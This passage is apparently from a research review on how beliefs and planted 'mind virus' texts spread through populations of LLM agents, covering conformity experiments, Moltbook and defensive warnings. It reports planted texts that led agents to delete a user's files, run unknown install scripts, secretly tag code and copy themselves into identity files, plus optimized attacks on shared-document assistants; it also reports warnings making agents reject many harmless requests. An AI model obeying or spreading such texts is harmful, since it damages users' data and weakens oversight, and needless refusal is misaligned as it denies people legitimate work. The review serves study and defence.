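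The belief persists because every agent in a fully converted group reads that all ten of its peers still accept the claim, so it has no reason to drop it. The agents' prompt also stated that they currently believed the claim, which may have helped. They received no outside information, such as the actual temperature. The experiment shows that a consensus can sustain itself without its original advocates, but it didn't test whether the consensus would survive contrary evidence.

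These results come from two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, that gave one-word answers about weather and traffic. Peers offered no arguments, and there were no rival claims. Adopting an ideology also involves more than agreeing in one word. The S-shape and the advantage of clusters may well carry over to ideologies, but there is little reason to expect that three experts would be enough to convert an agent.

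### Prestige is not expertise

An agent that accepts a meteorologist's forecast is weighing evidence sensibly, not showing prestige bias, so a source's reliability is only a proxy for its prestige. A test for prestige has to keep the message fixed and change only the speaker's standing, and the speaker should have neither special knowledge of the subject nor the power to give orders. Few experiments with AI models meet all these conditions.

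*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) used a method similar to a test of prestige, but it tested expertise. It gave four models yes-or-no questions along with the unanimous answer of up to nine others, described in the prompt as experts, friends or other language models. Those answers were right half the time, whatever the label. When all nine others were wrong, the models gave the wrong answer to 37 percent of reading questions if the others were called experts and 16 percent if they were called language models. For moral judgements the figures were 64 and 39 percent. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

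Job titles are closer to prestige, although they also suggest power. In Qu, Fu and Hu's *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), a model answered a question, read one-line answers from six simulated colleagues, then answered again. When the colleagues disagreed among themselves, models abandoned 15.6 percent of their correct answers. Giving one colleague a title such as "team leader" raised this to 20.6 percent. When all six colleagues gave the same wrong answer and none had a title, models abandoned 62.9 percent, so unanimity had a far larger effect than one colleague's title.

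Qu et al. also report that models followed titled colleagues more often as the number of titled colleagues grew from one to five. This doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because the colleagues without titles always gave the opposite answer. The titled side therefore grew from a minority of one to a majority of five, and the models may have followed the larger group.

Rank also helps in conversation. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, paired agents in unequal roles, such as a school principal and a teacher, and started each conversation with arguments from an existing set of dialogues. In all six models, senior agents persuaded their partners more often than junior ones did, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. However, senior persuaders always had junior listeners, so part of the difference might exist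 because agents in junior roles are easier to persuade, whoever is talking to them.

Fame is the closest thing to prestige that researchers have varied. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a test in which an LLM rated business models after being told that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person named Saeid Kazemi backed them. Ratings were about 13 points higher with the two famous names than with the unknown one. Neither famous man could give the LLM orders, so power can't explain the difference. But both have a record in business, so their backing is some evidence about a company. The unknown name may also suggest a different national origin, which could itself affect the ratings. *Prestige over merit* (2025) reports a similar effect in simulated peer review, where models judged papers from less prestigious institutions more harshly.

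In YS's group discussions, however, agents followed a norm about as often when it had only weak support from peers as when the highest authority ordered it. But agents conformed so often that authority had little room to increase conformity, and the message wasn't held constant because each level of authority came with different norms.

These experiments suggest that standing gives a speaker a modest advantage and recognised expertise gives a larger one. A cleaner test of prestige would use an agent that others admire for something irrelevant, such as its poems. If that agent persuaded more agents to adopt the never-delete belief than an unknown peer did with the same words, prestige would be the likely reason.

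### How early votes decide what gets read

Many websites measure a post's standing by its number of votes. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested the effect of votes by repeating the Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Their agents saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one population of 1,440 agents chose without information about the others, and sixteen populations of 720 agents each saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. Half of these sixteen also saw the most recommended songs at the top of the list.

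The songs were the same everywhere, so the population without counts shows how much agents liked each song on its own merits. When agents could see counts, their choices moved away from that baseline in every model, and the direction differed between populations. In all 13 models, when the list was sorted by popularity, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its merits did. Counts can influence both which titles an agent opens and whether it recommends what it has read.

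In the original experiment, people partly corrected such early accidents. Hashemi and colleagues measured how closely a song's popularity matched its merits in the first and second halves of each run. The match improved in 15 of the 16 human populations, while among agents it improved in some and worsened in others. The comparison is rough, since people listened to music and could sample as many songs as they liked, whereas agents read the lyrics of exactly four. Model choice also made a large difference. Models that scored higher on a general capability test tended to follow the crowd less, and GPT-5 strayed from its baseline about as far as people did.

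If posts about ideologies behave like songs, a mediocre ideology with a few early votes could overtake a better one, and the same ideology could succeed on one site and fail on another. But a vote count measures how many agents endorse a message, not who wrote it, so it isn't prestige in the strict sense.

### When a majority overrides a model's own leaning

Songs and forecasts involve no deep convictions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested majorities on political and social opinions. Each group consisted of copies of one model, usually 50, and each copy supported one of two opinions. At every step, one agent chosen at random learned what all the others supported and then chose again, with no memory of earlier steps. They tested 100 pairs of opinions on nine models, and nearly all of the results fit the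 same S-shaped curve:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh\big(\beta(m + h)\big)\right]$$

*P* is the chance that the agent chooses the first opinion, and *m* is that opinion's lead, from −1 if nobody supports it to 1 if everybody does. The constant β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures the model's leaning towards the first opinion. If β is 2 and the model has no leaning, the next agent sides with a 60 percent majority (*m* = 0.2) 69 percent of the time.

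The formula shows when a group can get stuck with an opinion that its model is biased against. Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.2, which gives the model a mild bias toward the first opinion. The second opinion then declines if it starts with less than about 71 percent support, and settles at about 94 percent if it starts with more. If *h* is above about 0.27 with the same β, the bias is too strong for the group to get stuck, and even a group that almost unanimously holds the second opinion eventually returns to the first.

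Both outcomes occurred in practice. When copies of Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved to self-identification. When 90 percent started with biological sex classification, almost every group ended up there. But with "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels", the same model always ended up favouring renewables, however few agents supported them at first. According to the formula, groups could get stuck, as in the gender example, on more than 60 percent of opinion pairs in Gemma and about 30 percent in ChatGPT.

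De Marzo and colleagues call a stuck group misaligned if it holds the view that its model would not have reached from an even split, whether or not that view is harmful. The agents did not argue or remember anything, so the study shows the effect of a tally of opinions alone.

With β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, the formula predicts that a new view with one supporter in 50 will on average stall at about 6 percent support, even though the model leans towards it. Something has to push it past the tipping point before it can spread further. In one experiment with Gemma, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50. The group switched to the opinion about sex and gender that the model leaned against, and kept it after the stubborn agents had left. When they repeated the experiment with opinions about energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting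 effect.

### How large a minority has to be

Stubborn agents are a standard tool in research on conventions, such as which word to use for a thing. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a guessing game in random pairs. Each agent in a pair picked one of ten letters, and both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds and wasn't told that it was part of a larger group. Every group still settled on a single letter.

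Some letters won much more often than others, even in models that showed no preference among them at the start. Agents almost always kept a letter that had just succeeded and changed one that had just failed. But after a mixture of successes and failures, they treated the letters unequally, and these small differences added up over many rounds. Asking agents one at a time what they prefer can therefore fail to predict what a group will choose.

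Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents who always used a different letter from the rest. If this committed minority was large enough, the whole group switched to its letter. The size needed depended on the letters, because a letter that usually won was harder to displace. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured this for many pairs of words in models of very large groups. In one model, a committed minority of just 3 percent could move the group from one word to another, but the reverse change took more than 63 percent. Some changes happened without any committed agents, and others were impossible however many there were. A similar experiment with people had found a tipping point of 25 percent, but agents seem to have no single tipping point.

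If a group resists a minority's push to change directly from A to B, the minority may still succeed by moving it from A to C and then from C to B. Flint and colleagues found that fewer than 10 percent of the possible routes with one intermediate step required fewer committed agents in total than the direct route, so the minority would have to choose that step well. An ideology might spread this way through a milder version of itself, though the agents in these experiments were trying to match their partners, not defend a set of values. That goal gave them a reason to go along with the minority once it was large enough.

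In YS's discussions, a single dissenter had little effect, even though the prompts had assigned the dissenter's view to 80 percent of each group. After two rounds, the dissenter sent one message raising serious concerns about the norm and asking whether anyone else shared them. Open opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points, YS's threshold for success, in 48 percent of scenarios with GPT-4o, but in 26 percent or fewer with each of the other seven models, and never with Kimi-K2.7. A minority's influence may come from persistence, since the committed agents in the guessing game repeated their choice every time, whereas the dissenter spoke only once.

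### Group labels and like-minded neighbours

The experiments on majorities treat all peers alike, but agents' responses may depend on which group the majority belongs to. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models the same wrong answer from seven peers and changed only the peers' group labels. Without labels, models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time. The table shows how often they switched when the peers were labelled as members of the model's own group or of another group.

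| How the prompt divided the groups | Peers from own group | Peers from other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| "Group Blue" and "Group Green" | 16.4% | 4.2% |

A majority lost more influence by belonging to a different group from the model than it gained by belonging to the same one. The most arbitrary division had the largest effect, and humans were the only outsiders whom models didn't significantly discount. The row for model families also tests whether an AI model's name affects its influence. It suggests that an ideology may spread less easily from one company's agents to another's, which would be due to group membership rather than the prestige of a particular name.

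When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to think step by step before answering, conformity without labels fell to 6.7 percent. The differences between groups were no longer significant on average, though a small effect remained for the blue and green groups. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) criticises earlier studies of group labels because the agents never interacted with the peers they judged and lost nothing by favouring their own side. The first criticism also applies to Soffer and colleagues' study, where the peers were only lines in a prompt.

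Agents may also talk mostly to others who share their views, a pattern that sociologists call homophily. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, built five networks that ranged from no homophily to complete homophily. Neighbouring agents debated whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced, and could move one step towards or away from each other's opinion on a seven-point scale. Opinions converged more easily when links between the two camps were common, while the camps could keep their separate views when agents mostly had like-minded neighbours. The pattern depended heavily on which of two models the agents ran on. The study used only one network for each level of homophily, so some of the differences may come from the particular networks rather than from homophily.

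Clusters can thus help an ideology start and also keep it contained. Suppose an agent adopts an ideology when at least 3 of its 10 neighbours hold it. In a fully connected team, a few believers can soon convert the rest. But an outsider with only one neighbour in that team will see only one believer there, even after the whole team has converted. The ideology can spread beyond the team only if some outsiders have at least three neighbours inside it.

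### Do agents drift towards the truth?

The strongest evidence against all this is that agents sometimes converge on accurate claims whatever their peers think. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-Based Agents* (Chuang et al., 2024) reported this in an early study of groups of agents that played people with different opinions. According to *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026), the agents in that study were strongly biased towards accurate information and moved towards a consensus regardless of the characters they played. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) reports that the groups split into camps only when the researchers gave the agents a confirmation bias. On this evidence, a false ideology should fade as agents discuss it.

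Newer work confirms that there is a pull, but suggests that it is towards the model's own opinion. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) found that in discussions between agents, most models were influenced more by the topic than by the other agent. The topic pulled them largely towards the opinion that the model gave when asked alone. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, reached a similar result in larger networks discussing contested topics. In one of the formulas they fitted to the discussions, an agent's next opinion *x*′ is a weighted average of three others:

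$$x' = w_1 n + w_2 s + w_3 c$$

Here *n* is the average opinion of the agent's neighbours, *s* is the agent's starting opinion, and *c* is a fixed opinion that depends on the model and the topic. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and the three weights add up to 1. Including *c* reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88 percent.

The model's own opinion can move a whole group from one side of a question to the other, even if no agent ever meets another that disagrees with it. Suppose every agent starts at −0.5, the model's own opinion is 0.6, and each agent gives a weight of 0.5 to its neighbours' opinions, 0.2 to its own first opinion and 0.3 to the model's opinion. The group then settles at (0.2 × −0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6)/0.5 = 0.16.

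When models know the facts, their own opinions are accurate, and the group will appear to drift towards the truth. In Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment, models working alone got 10 to 12 percent of the reading questions wrong. They got 16 percent wrong when nine other language models all gave the wrong answer, so the false majority had little effect.

Other results show that majorities can overcome this pull. Qu and colleagues found that unanimous peers talked smaller models out of 62.9 percent of their correct answers. They conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, because peers who were all wrong raised the rate of harmful changes by 47 points, while peers who were all right raised the rate of helpful changes by only 19. That comparison isn't quite fair, because both increases are measured from a mixed group in which three of the six peers already gave the right answer, so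 making everyone right was a smaller change than making everyone wrong. The questions that a model first got wrong were probably also harder. Even so, the experiment shows that a pull towards accuracy doesn't reliably protect a model from a false consensus.

De Marzo and colleagues' formula accounts for both kinds of result. When the model's leaning *h* is strong, the group returns to it from almost any starting point, as Gemma did with renewable energy. When *h* is weak, a large enough majority can keep the group at the majority's position. Much of an ideology consists of values, which may have no accurate answer for the group to move towards. If the model's leaning on those values is also weak, majorities should matter more for ideologies than for facts.

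## Why do some agents take up an ideology and others refuse it?

A text that takes over a team of agents running on one model can fail completely in a team running on another. To find out why, researchers keep the text fixed and change the agents that receive it, for example by giving them a different identity file, some work to do or a warning.

### Two kinds of refusal

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the same AI-supremacy text on six-agent teams running on different models. It spread in teams of Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not in teams of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The idea of AI welfare generally spread regardless of the model, except in DeepSeek teams, apparently because their agents weren't capable enough to record the idea in their memory files.

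These results suggest that more capable models are better at resisting harmful ideologies, but the action texts don't fit that pattern. Besides the cryptocurrency advertisement, these included texts that got agents to secretly tag code files, delete a user's files or run an installation script from an unknown source. Sonnet 4.6 was immune to these texts, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the less capable Haiku 4.5.

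One possible explanation is that GPT-5.4 and Haiku mainly judge whether a text's content is harmful. The AI-supremacy text openly opposes human control, whereas the action texts present their requests as useful. The file-deleting text, for example, describes the user's files as clutter that a previous user left on a shared machine. In one run, a Haiku agent believed this and deleted the user's research notes and passwords, even though its identity file included advice to treat the user's data with respect.

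Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seem to object to the copying itself. When Papadopoulos and colleagues put an action text in a Sonnet agent's own identity file, the agent typically refused and warned the agent it was supposed to convert. A Gemini 3.1 Pro agent wrote that self-replication would be unsafe "even if the current payload is benign". The researchers also failed to find texts that would spread among Sonnet agents, even when the action was harmless. If Sonnet objected only to harmful content, some of the texts with harmless actions should have spread.

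AI welfare apparently spread in Sonnet's teams too, so Sonnet doesn't refuse every ideology. The agents in those teams only had to take up a subject that a colleague had raised, not copy a text into their own instructions.

The evidence of immunity is stronger for Haiku than for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 resisted the AI-supremacy text, but the researchers had selected that text on Gemini 3 Flash. Nobody has reported searching for a harmful ideology that works on GPT-5.4, whereas such searches on Haiku always failed. The ranking of models by resistance also depends on the text. On the imitation of Moltbook, the installation-script text that had some success with Gemini 3 Flash spread in only about 5 percent of attempts with GPT-5.4 and didn't work on Haiku.

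### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of these experiments, but a related study from September 2026, *Share-Borne AI Virus*, tested newer models. It simulated groups of 3 to 12 people, each with a personal assistant. The assistants couldn't message one another, but they read and wrote documents that their users shared. The researchers planted a goal in one document and counted how many assistants stored it in memory.

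| Model | Assistants that took up the goal | Chance of taking it up after reading a document that contained it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% |

The models differed much more in how far the goal spread than in how readily an assistant took it up. Assistants running on Luna and Kimi often stored the goal but left it out of the documents they wrote, so fewer other assistants encountered it.

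The study also shows how much a model's immunity can depend on the effort behind an attack. The researchers tuned the text separately for each model, which took 4,002 development jobs for Luna. They stopped work on another model, Grok 4.6, after 571 jobs because of the cost, though Luna had looked about as resistant at a comparable stage. The researchers conclude that a successful text is more expensive to find for stronger models but can still be found. However, their method differs considerably from persuasion between agents, because an outside server restored the text's wording whenever an assistant sent the server a document.

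### Empty identities and busy agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues also replaced the receiving agents' default identity file with one containing only a statement that the agent's soul was not yet defined. The action texts then spread more easily, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro became less resistant.

This might be because an agent without an identity is open to any it is offered, or because the default file contains advice about being careful. The researchers also gave agents one of five detailed personalities, including a zen master and a pirate, but these did not protect them. The pirate, for example, ran the installation script and promised, in dialect, to carry the text through any storm. A well-defined identity is therefore not enough, which makes it more likely that the advice in the default file helps.

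Ideologies spread less when the agents had work to do, mainly because the work distracted the carriers. In one failed transmission, a carrier started up, read the cryptocurrency text in its files and decided to keep the advertisement. It then found its notes on a half-finished app for tracking books and asked the other agent what the next task was, without ever mentioning the text.

An agent busy with work still carries the idea and may pass it on once it has less to do. Suppose work reduces a carrier's chance of converting each agent it meets from 55 to 20 percent. The carrier will still produce one new carrier, on average, after five meetings. Work therefore slows the spread but stops it only if carriers lose the text before meeting enough agents.

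Distraction may also help explain why ideologies did so much worse in the two-step network, where they had to pass through a teammate with tasks of its own.

### Messages from strangers

Agents may trust other agents too readily. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) cites a study in which researchers got all 18 models tested to carry out malicious requests from other agents that they would have refused from a human. If that trust depends on a message's apparent source, changing the apparent source should change how agents respond.

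In one test, Papadopoulos and colleagues told agents that they had signed up to an "agent network" and would meet new agents there. The action texts then spread much less. One agent replied that it couldn't verify the sender's identity and that passing the text on would spread something nobody had checked. It offered to look at the installation command separately but refused to put the text in its identity file.

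The new prompt also encouraged agents to talk to one another, whereas the usual prompt told them to continue or find a task. More conversation would normally help a text spread, so the drop is good evidence that the agents had become more suspicious. The effect may depend on the wording, since the agents might have trusted a stranger introduced as a colleague.

### A warning that agents can pass on

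The most effective protection was a short paragraph at the end of the default identity file. It said that some agents had caught "mind viruses" and included a request to help stop them. It also gave a simple test, which was that a request to do something and pass it on to the next agent is a mind virus, and the agent should not comply. A model wrote the paragraph in a single attempt. With it in place, the action texts almost completely stopped spreading.

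Papadopoulos and colleagues then searched for action texts that could overcome the warning, using agents running on Haiku 4.5. The model that rewrote the texts could read the failed conversations. After 15 generations and more than 150 texts, none had spread beyond the first new agent. In a few cases that agent carried out the action but refused to pass the text on. Searches of about the same length had usually found working texts for agents without a warning, so the warning made such texts much harder to find.

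A text that explicitly asks agents to pass it on matches the description in the warning, but agents tend to let the idea drop without such a request. The researchers found only one version of the cryptocurrency text that could convert even a single warned agent, and its chance of doing so was about 5 percent. That version presented the advertisement as a handy way to check that files had survived a reset, and only suggested mentioning it to others.

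Warned agents also persuaded carriers to drop the text. The researchers report many such cases but don't give a rate. One carrier replaced the text in its identity file with an account of how it had been manipulated. It credited the agent that had caught the problem and added rules for itself, such as not blindly following instructions in its own files. The warning had asked agents to help stop the spread, so the warned agents were following instructions.

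It isn't clear how long such a recovery lasts, because the researchers don't report exposing the recovered agents to a new text. One of the carrier's new rules was to consult other agents when unsure. That would help if it consulted an agent that had read the warning, but not if it consulted another carrier.

### Other messages, longer sessions and mixed groups

The warning may work less well against ideologies. The experiments that tested it used action texts, which contain an obvious request to do something and pass it on. But in the whale-welfare run, agents spread the idea by inviting one another to join a project. Warned agents might not recognise such an invitation as a mind virus.

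Long sessions could weaken the warning too. The agents had ten turns each and little else in their context. An agent that works for days might have hundreds of pages of text between the warning and the message it needs to judge. OpenClaw might also cut off a warning at the end of a long identity file.

An agent that can edit its identity file could also delete the warning. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a study of agents on Moltbook, kept its agents from editing their own identity files so that their personalities wouldn't drift. This restriction would also stop agents from writing an ideology into their identity files, from which it spreads best. But if someone had already put an ideology there, the agent couldn't remove it, even if a warned agent urged it to.

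Nobody has tested how the warning works in a group where only some agents have it. A simple model gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose carriers keep the text until a warned agent talks them out of it, and all agents meet at random. Let *v* be the share of agents that have the warning, *p* the chance that a carrier converts an unwarned agent it meets, and *c* the chance that a warned agent cures a carrier it meets. Each carrier then produces, on average,

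$$R = \frac{(1-v)\,p}{v\,c}$$

new carriers before it is cured. With *p* at 0.55 and *c* at 0.5, the text dies out if more than about 52 percent of agents have the warning. If warned agents cure only one carrier in ten, the necessary share rises to 85 percent. Models that warn others without being told to, as Sonnet did, would count as warned agents in this calculation.

But real agents don't meet at random. If 90 percent of a company's agents have the warning but nobody on one team does, the text can still spread through that team.

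### When caution blocks good advice

A general warning could also make agents reject sound advice. Papadopoulos and colleagues didn't measure this, but an earlier study suggests that the effect can be large. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents on OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. They gave one agent an instruction that would destroy equipment if followed, often disguised as an emergency, and recorded whether any agent carried it out. In a separate test, they gave agents unusual but harmless requests.

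Some agents had a warning in their instructions. Others had a false memory of safely handling a different malicious request, such as one to send the laboratory's microscope to a stranger. The "active" versions also encouraged agents to stop the instruction from spreading.

| Protection | Simulations without sabotage | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
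| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of active resistance | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The warnings prevented some sabotage but made agents reject many more harmless requests. At these rates, if agents received 1,000 unusual requests and 10 were malicious, the ordinary warning would prevent about one act of sabotage and lead agents to reject about 345 more harmless requests. False memories gave similar protection without measurably increasing rejections of harmless requests, perhaps because an example shows more precisely what to refuse. If so, the carrier that wrote down how it had been manipulated may have protected itself better than a general warning would have.

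The results varied by model. For one version of GPT-4o, the active warning eliminated sabotage but reduced acceptance of harmless requests from 92 to 17 percent. For GPT-3.5, sabotage was more common with either warning than without one. These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at telling harmless requests from malicious ones.

The mind-virus warning is narrower than the laboratory warnings, so it should cause fewer mistakes with ordinary requests. But useful advice often needs to be passed on too. If an agent discovers that a software update destroys data, it should tell its colleagues to avoid the update and warn others. The warning's criterion, taken literally, would class that message as a mind virus. One warned agent admitted that it might have misjudged a legitimate test, and apologised in case it had.

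Checking what agents store may have fewer drawbacks than making them suspicious of every message. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a program that looks for stored instructions that seem to come from someone other than the user. It caught every memory containing the main planted text, but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. Researchers could test the mind-virus warning similarly by giving warned agents both ideologies and sound advice, all with the same request to pass the message on.

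## Do ideologies arise and spread when nobody plants them?

In the mind-virus experiments, researchers wrote each ideology into a seed agent's instructions. An ideology that nobody planted might arise because many agents draw the same conclusion from the same kind of work, or because one agent makes up a creed that others adopt. A controlled experiment has tested the first possibility. The evidence for the second comes mostly from two social networks where thousands of agents met, but where no experimenter controlled what their owners told them.

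### Repetitive work and faith in the system

Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four that processed text. Its job was to summarise a technical document according to strict rules. They ran 3,680 sessions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four conditions independently:

- **Workload.** The manager either accepted the summary quickly and gave clear feedback, or rejected adequate work for five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong.
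- **Pay.** After the task, agents learned that all four workers had received equal credits, or that pay was unequal because of performance, a coin flip or a bias towards a human-operated system.
- **Tone.** The manager was either respectful or curt.
- **Threat.** Half of the agents read that low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

No prompt mentioned an ideology. Afterwards, each agent rated its agreement with political statements on a scale of 1 to 7 and wrote tweets and opinion pieces about its experience.

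Only the workload made a clear difference. Agents whose work the manager kept rejecting had less faith in the legitimacy of the system, and the largest change was in their agreement that society needs radical restructuring. The shift was only about 2 to 5 percent of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points, but copies of one model give such similar answers that a small shift can be a large standardised effect. Sonnet had the largest effect, with Cohen's *d* of −0.6, meaning its average fell by 0.6 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen overworked Sonnet agent would have less faith in the system than a randomly chosen lightly worked one about 66 percent of the time.

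The effects on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were smaller and mostly limited to their views of the system's legitimacy. Overworked Sonnet agents also became more supportive of redistribution and labour unions, more critical of inequality, and more inclined to think that AI companies owe their models fair treatment. Without the heavy workload, Sonnet was the least progressive of the three.

Hall and colleagues suggest that the agents were playing a role. Models are trained on a lot of text by and about people in thankless jobs, so a model whose context describes such a job may write like someone who has one. This would explain why "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the words most typical of the overworked agents' tweets and opinion pieces. It is less clear why curt managers, arbitrary pay and threats of replacement had so little effect, since people complain about those too. Perhaps the rejections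 mattered more because they filled several rounds of conversation, whereas an agent learned about its pay in a single message.

The same pattern makes it less likely that agents were guessing what the researchers hoped to find. Some agents' writing showed they knew they were in a study. But a coin flip that decides everyone's pay is at least as strong a hint about the researchers' hopes as a fussy manager, and it had no comparable effect.

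A more serious problem is that the heavy workload also made the conversation longer. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving another group five or six rounds of revision with useful feedback each time. If those agents also lost faith in the system, the length of the session would explain the change better than the arbitrary rejections.

Contact between agents and human instruction don't explain the shared views in the main experiment, because its design gave agents no way to pass political opinions to each other and nobody had told them what to think. The other two explanations, shared circumstances and shared models, both apply. The workload caused the difference between the groups, and each model's training shaped how it responded. A company that gives a thousand agents the same tedious work could therefore find that all of them have become slightly more critical of the system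 without any of them persuading another.

### Notes to the next worker

In a follow-up of 320 sessions, Hall and colleagues tested whether the change could outlast a session. They asked agents to write two or three paragraphs for a future instance of themselves that would work in a different setting. They then gave these notes to new agents, all with the light workload. On average, the agents that read notes from overworked predecessors also became more critical of the system.

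The notes rarely mentioned politics and almost always described the work. In one note, a Gemini 3 Pro agent advised its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice" and to look for ways to appeal, but also to do the task as given. Most such notes wouldn't count as stored adoption.

The successors' views shifted anyway, probably because each successor read about an arbitrary workplace and drew the political conclusion for itself, as its predecessor had. In Sperber's terms, the successor reconstructed the view from evidence instead of copying it. A program that searched memory files for political statements would therefore miss the notes that passed on this view.

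The follow-up is small and tests only one handoff, from an agent to its successor. The agents wrote their notes because the researchers asked them to. If each successor picked up half of its predecessor's shift and then wrote its own note, Sonnet's effect of 0.6 would fall to 0.3 at the first successor and to less than 0.04 at the fourth. But even a weak effect could reach many agents if a company gave one overworked agent's notes to all its new agents.

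### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site modeled on Reddit where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. People connected their OpenClaw agents to it, and the agents checked the site at intervals, wrote posts and comments, voted, and joined topic communities called submolts. Within days, the agents seemed to have founded religions and governments and declared war on humanity.

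The site's count of 1.5 million registered agents was misleading. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each. Wiz researcher Nagli told Fortune (2026) of directing an agent to register a million accounts. If the 1.5 million includes those, the rest average about 29 per person. The site's database was also open to anyone, so people could post under any agent's name.

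*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) collected more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from the site's first eight months. Only about 185,000 agents ever posted or commented. The number active each week peaked near 124,000 soon after launch, then fell by more than 90%. By October, only a few dozen new agents were joining in each day, though the remaining agents still wrote about 10,000 posts a day.

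Activity on Moltbook resembled that of people on social media in many ways. A few posts attracted enormous discussions while most attracted little, and attention faded at a similar rate, with a ten-hour-old post receiving new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old one. Upvotes, however, rose less steeply with comments than they do on Reddit. A post with ten times as many comments as another has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but had only about six times as many on Moltbook.

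These regularities are weak evidence that agents share a culture. A site that shows popular posts first tends to produce a few huge discussions and many empty ones, whatever the posts are about. Scott Alexander points out in *Best Of Moltbook* (2026) that Reddit is also a major source of training text, so models should be unusually good at behaving like its users. Shared circumstances and shared training could explain much of the resemblance.

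The shape of the discussions matters more for the spread of ideologies. As discussions on Moltbook grew, they gained more direct responses to the original post but not longer chains of replies. Even in discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain typically had only three. Agents mostly responded to the original post and then moved on, whereas the agents in the chain of short meetings had ten turns each with a single partner. An agent trying to spread a creed on Moltbook usually had only one post or comment to do it. That would suit an idea that can spread through a single exposure better than one that needs discussion or repeated endorsement.

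### What counting words can show

In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claims for a spontaneous culture on Moltbook. They studied 27,269 agents over the first nine days and report that governance, economies and organised religion emerged within three to five days. They identified these institutions by searching about 483,000 posts and comments for keywords. Governance came up 99,952 times and religion 19,988 times.

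Such counts measure what agents talk about, but they can't separate a working government from a joke about one, or a believer from a critic. The number of communities is also a poor guide, because 47 percent of submolts went silent within an hour of being created. Zhang and colleagues found 50 submolts about religion. The most notable, devoted to a lobster-themed creed called Crustafarianism, had 51 subscribers and 153 posts, about one in 900 of all posts on the site.

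An older simulation, *Project Sid* (2024), had a similar problem. Researchers placed agents in the video game Minecraft and made some of them priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion whose god is a spaghetti monster. An agent counted as a direct convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". By this measure, the religion spread from town to town as priests and converts travelled.

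Agents could move up this scale but never down, so the number of converts could only grow. If every agent had a 2 percent chance of mentioning spaghetti in any conversation, 64 percent of them would count as at least indirect converts after 50 conversations, even if no agent's interest had increased. An agent that said it didn't believe in the Spaghetti Monster would count as a direct convert.

*Project Sid* still has an advantage over Moltbook because the origin of its religion is known. Human instructions explain the priests' behaviour. Contact best explains why other agents mentioned a spaghetti monster, since agents running on the same model are unlikely to have all come up with that phrase independently. Mentions of pasta are more ambiguous because they could also come from ordinary conversations about food. The simulation is therefore reasonable evidence that agents repeated a planted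 idea, but not that they believed it.

Nobody knows what instructions each agent on Moltbook had, and there are signs that people were closely involved. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and that about one agent in seven showed signs of coordination, such as duplicate content or numbered names. They leave open whether the agents shared beliefs or merely reproduced patterns from their training data.

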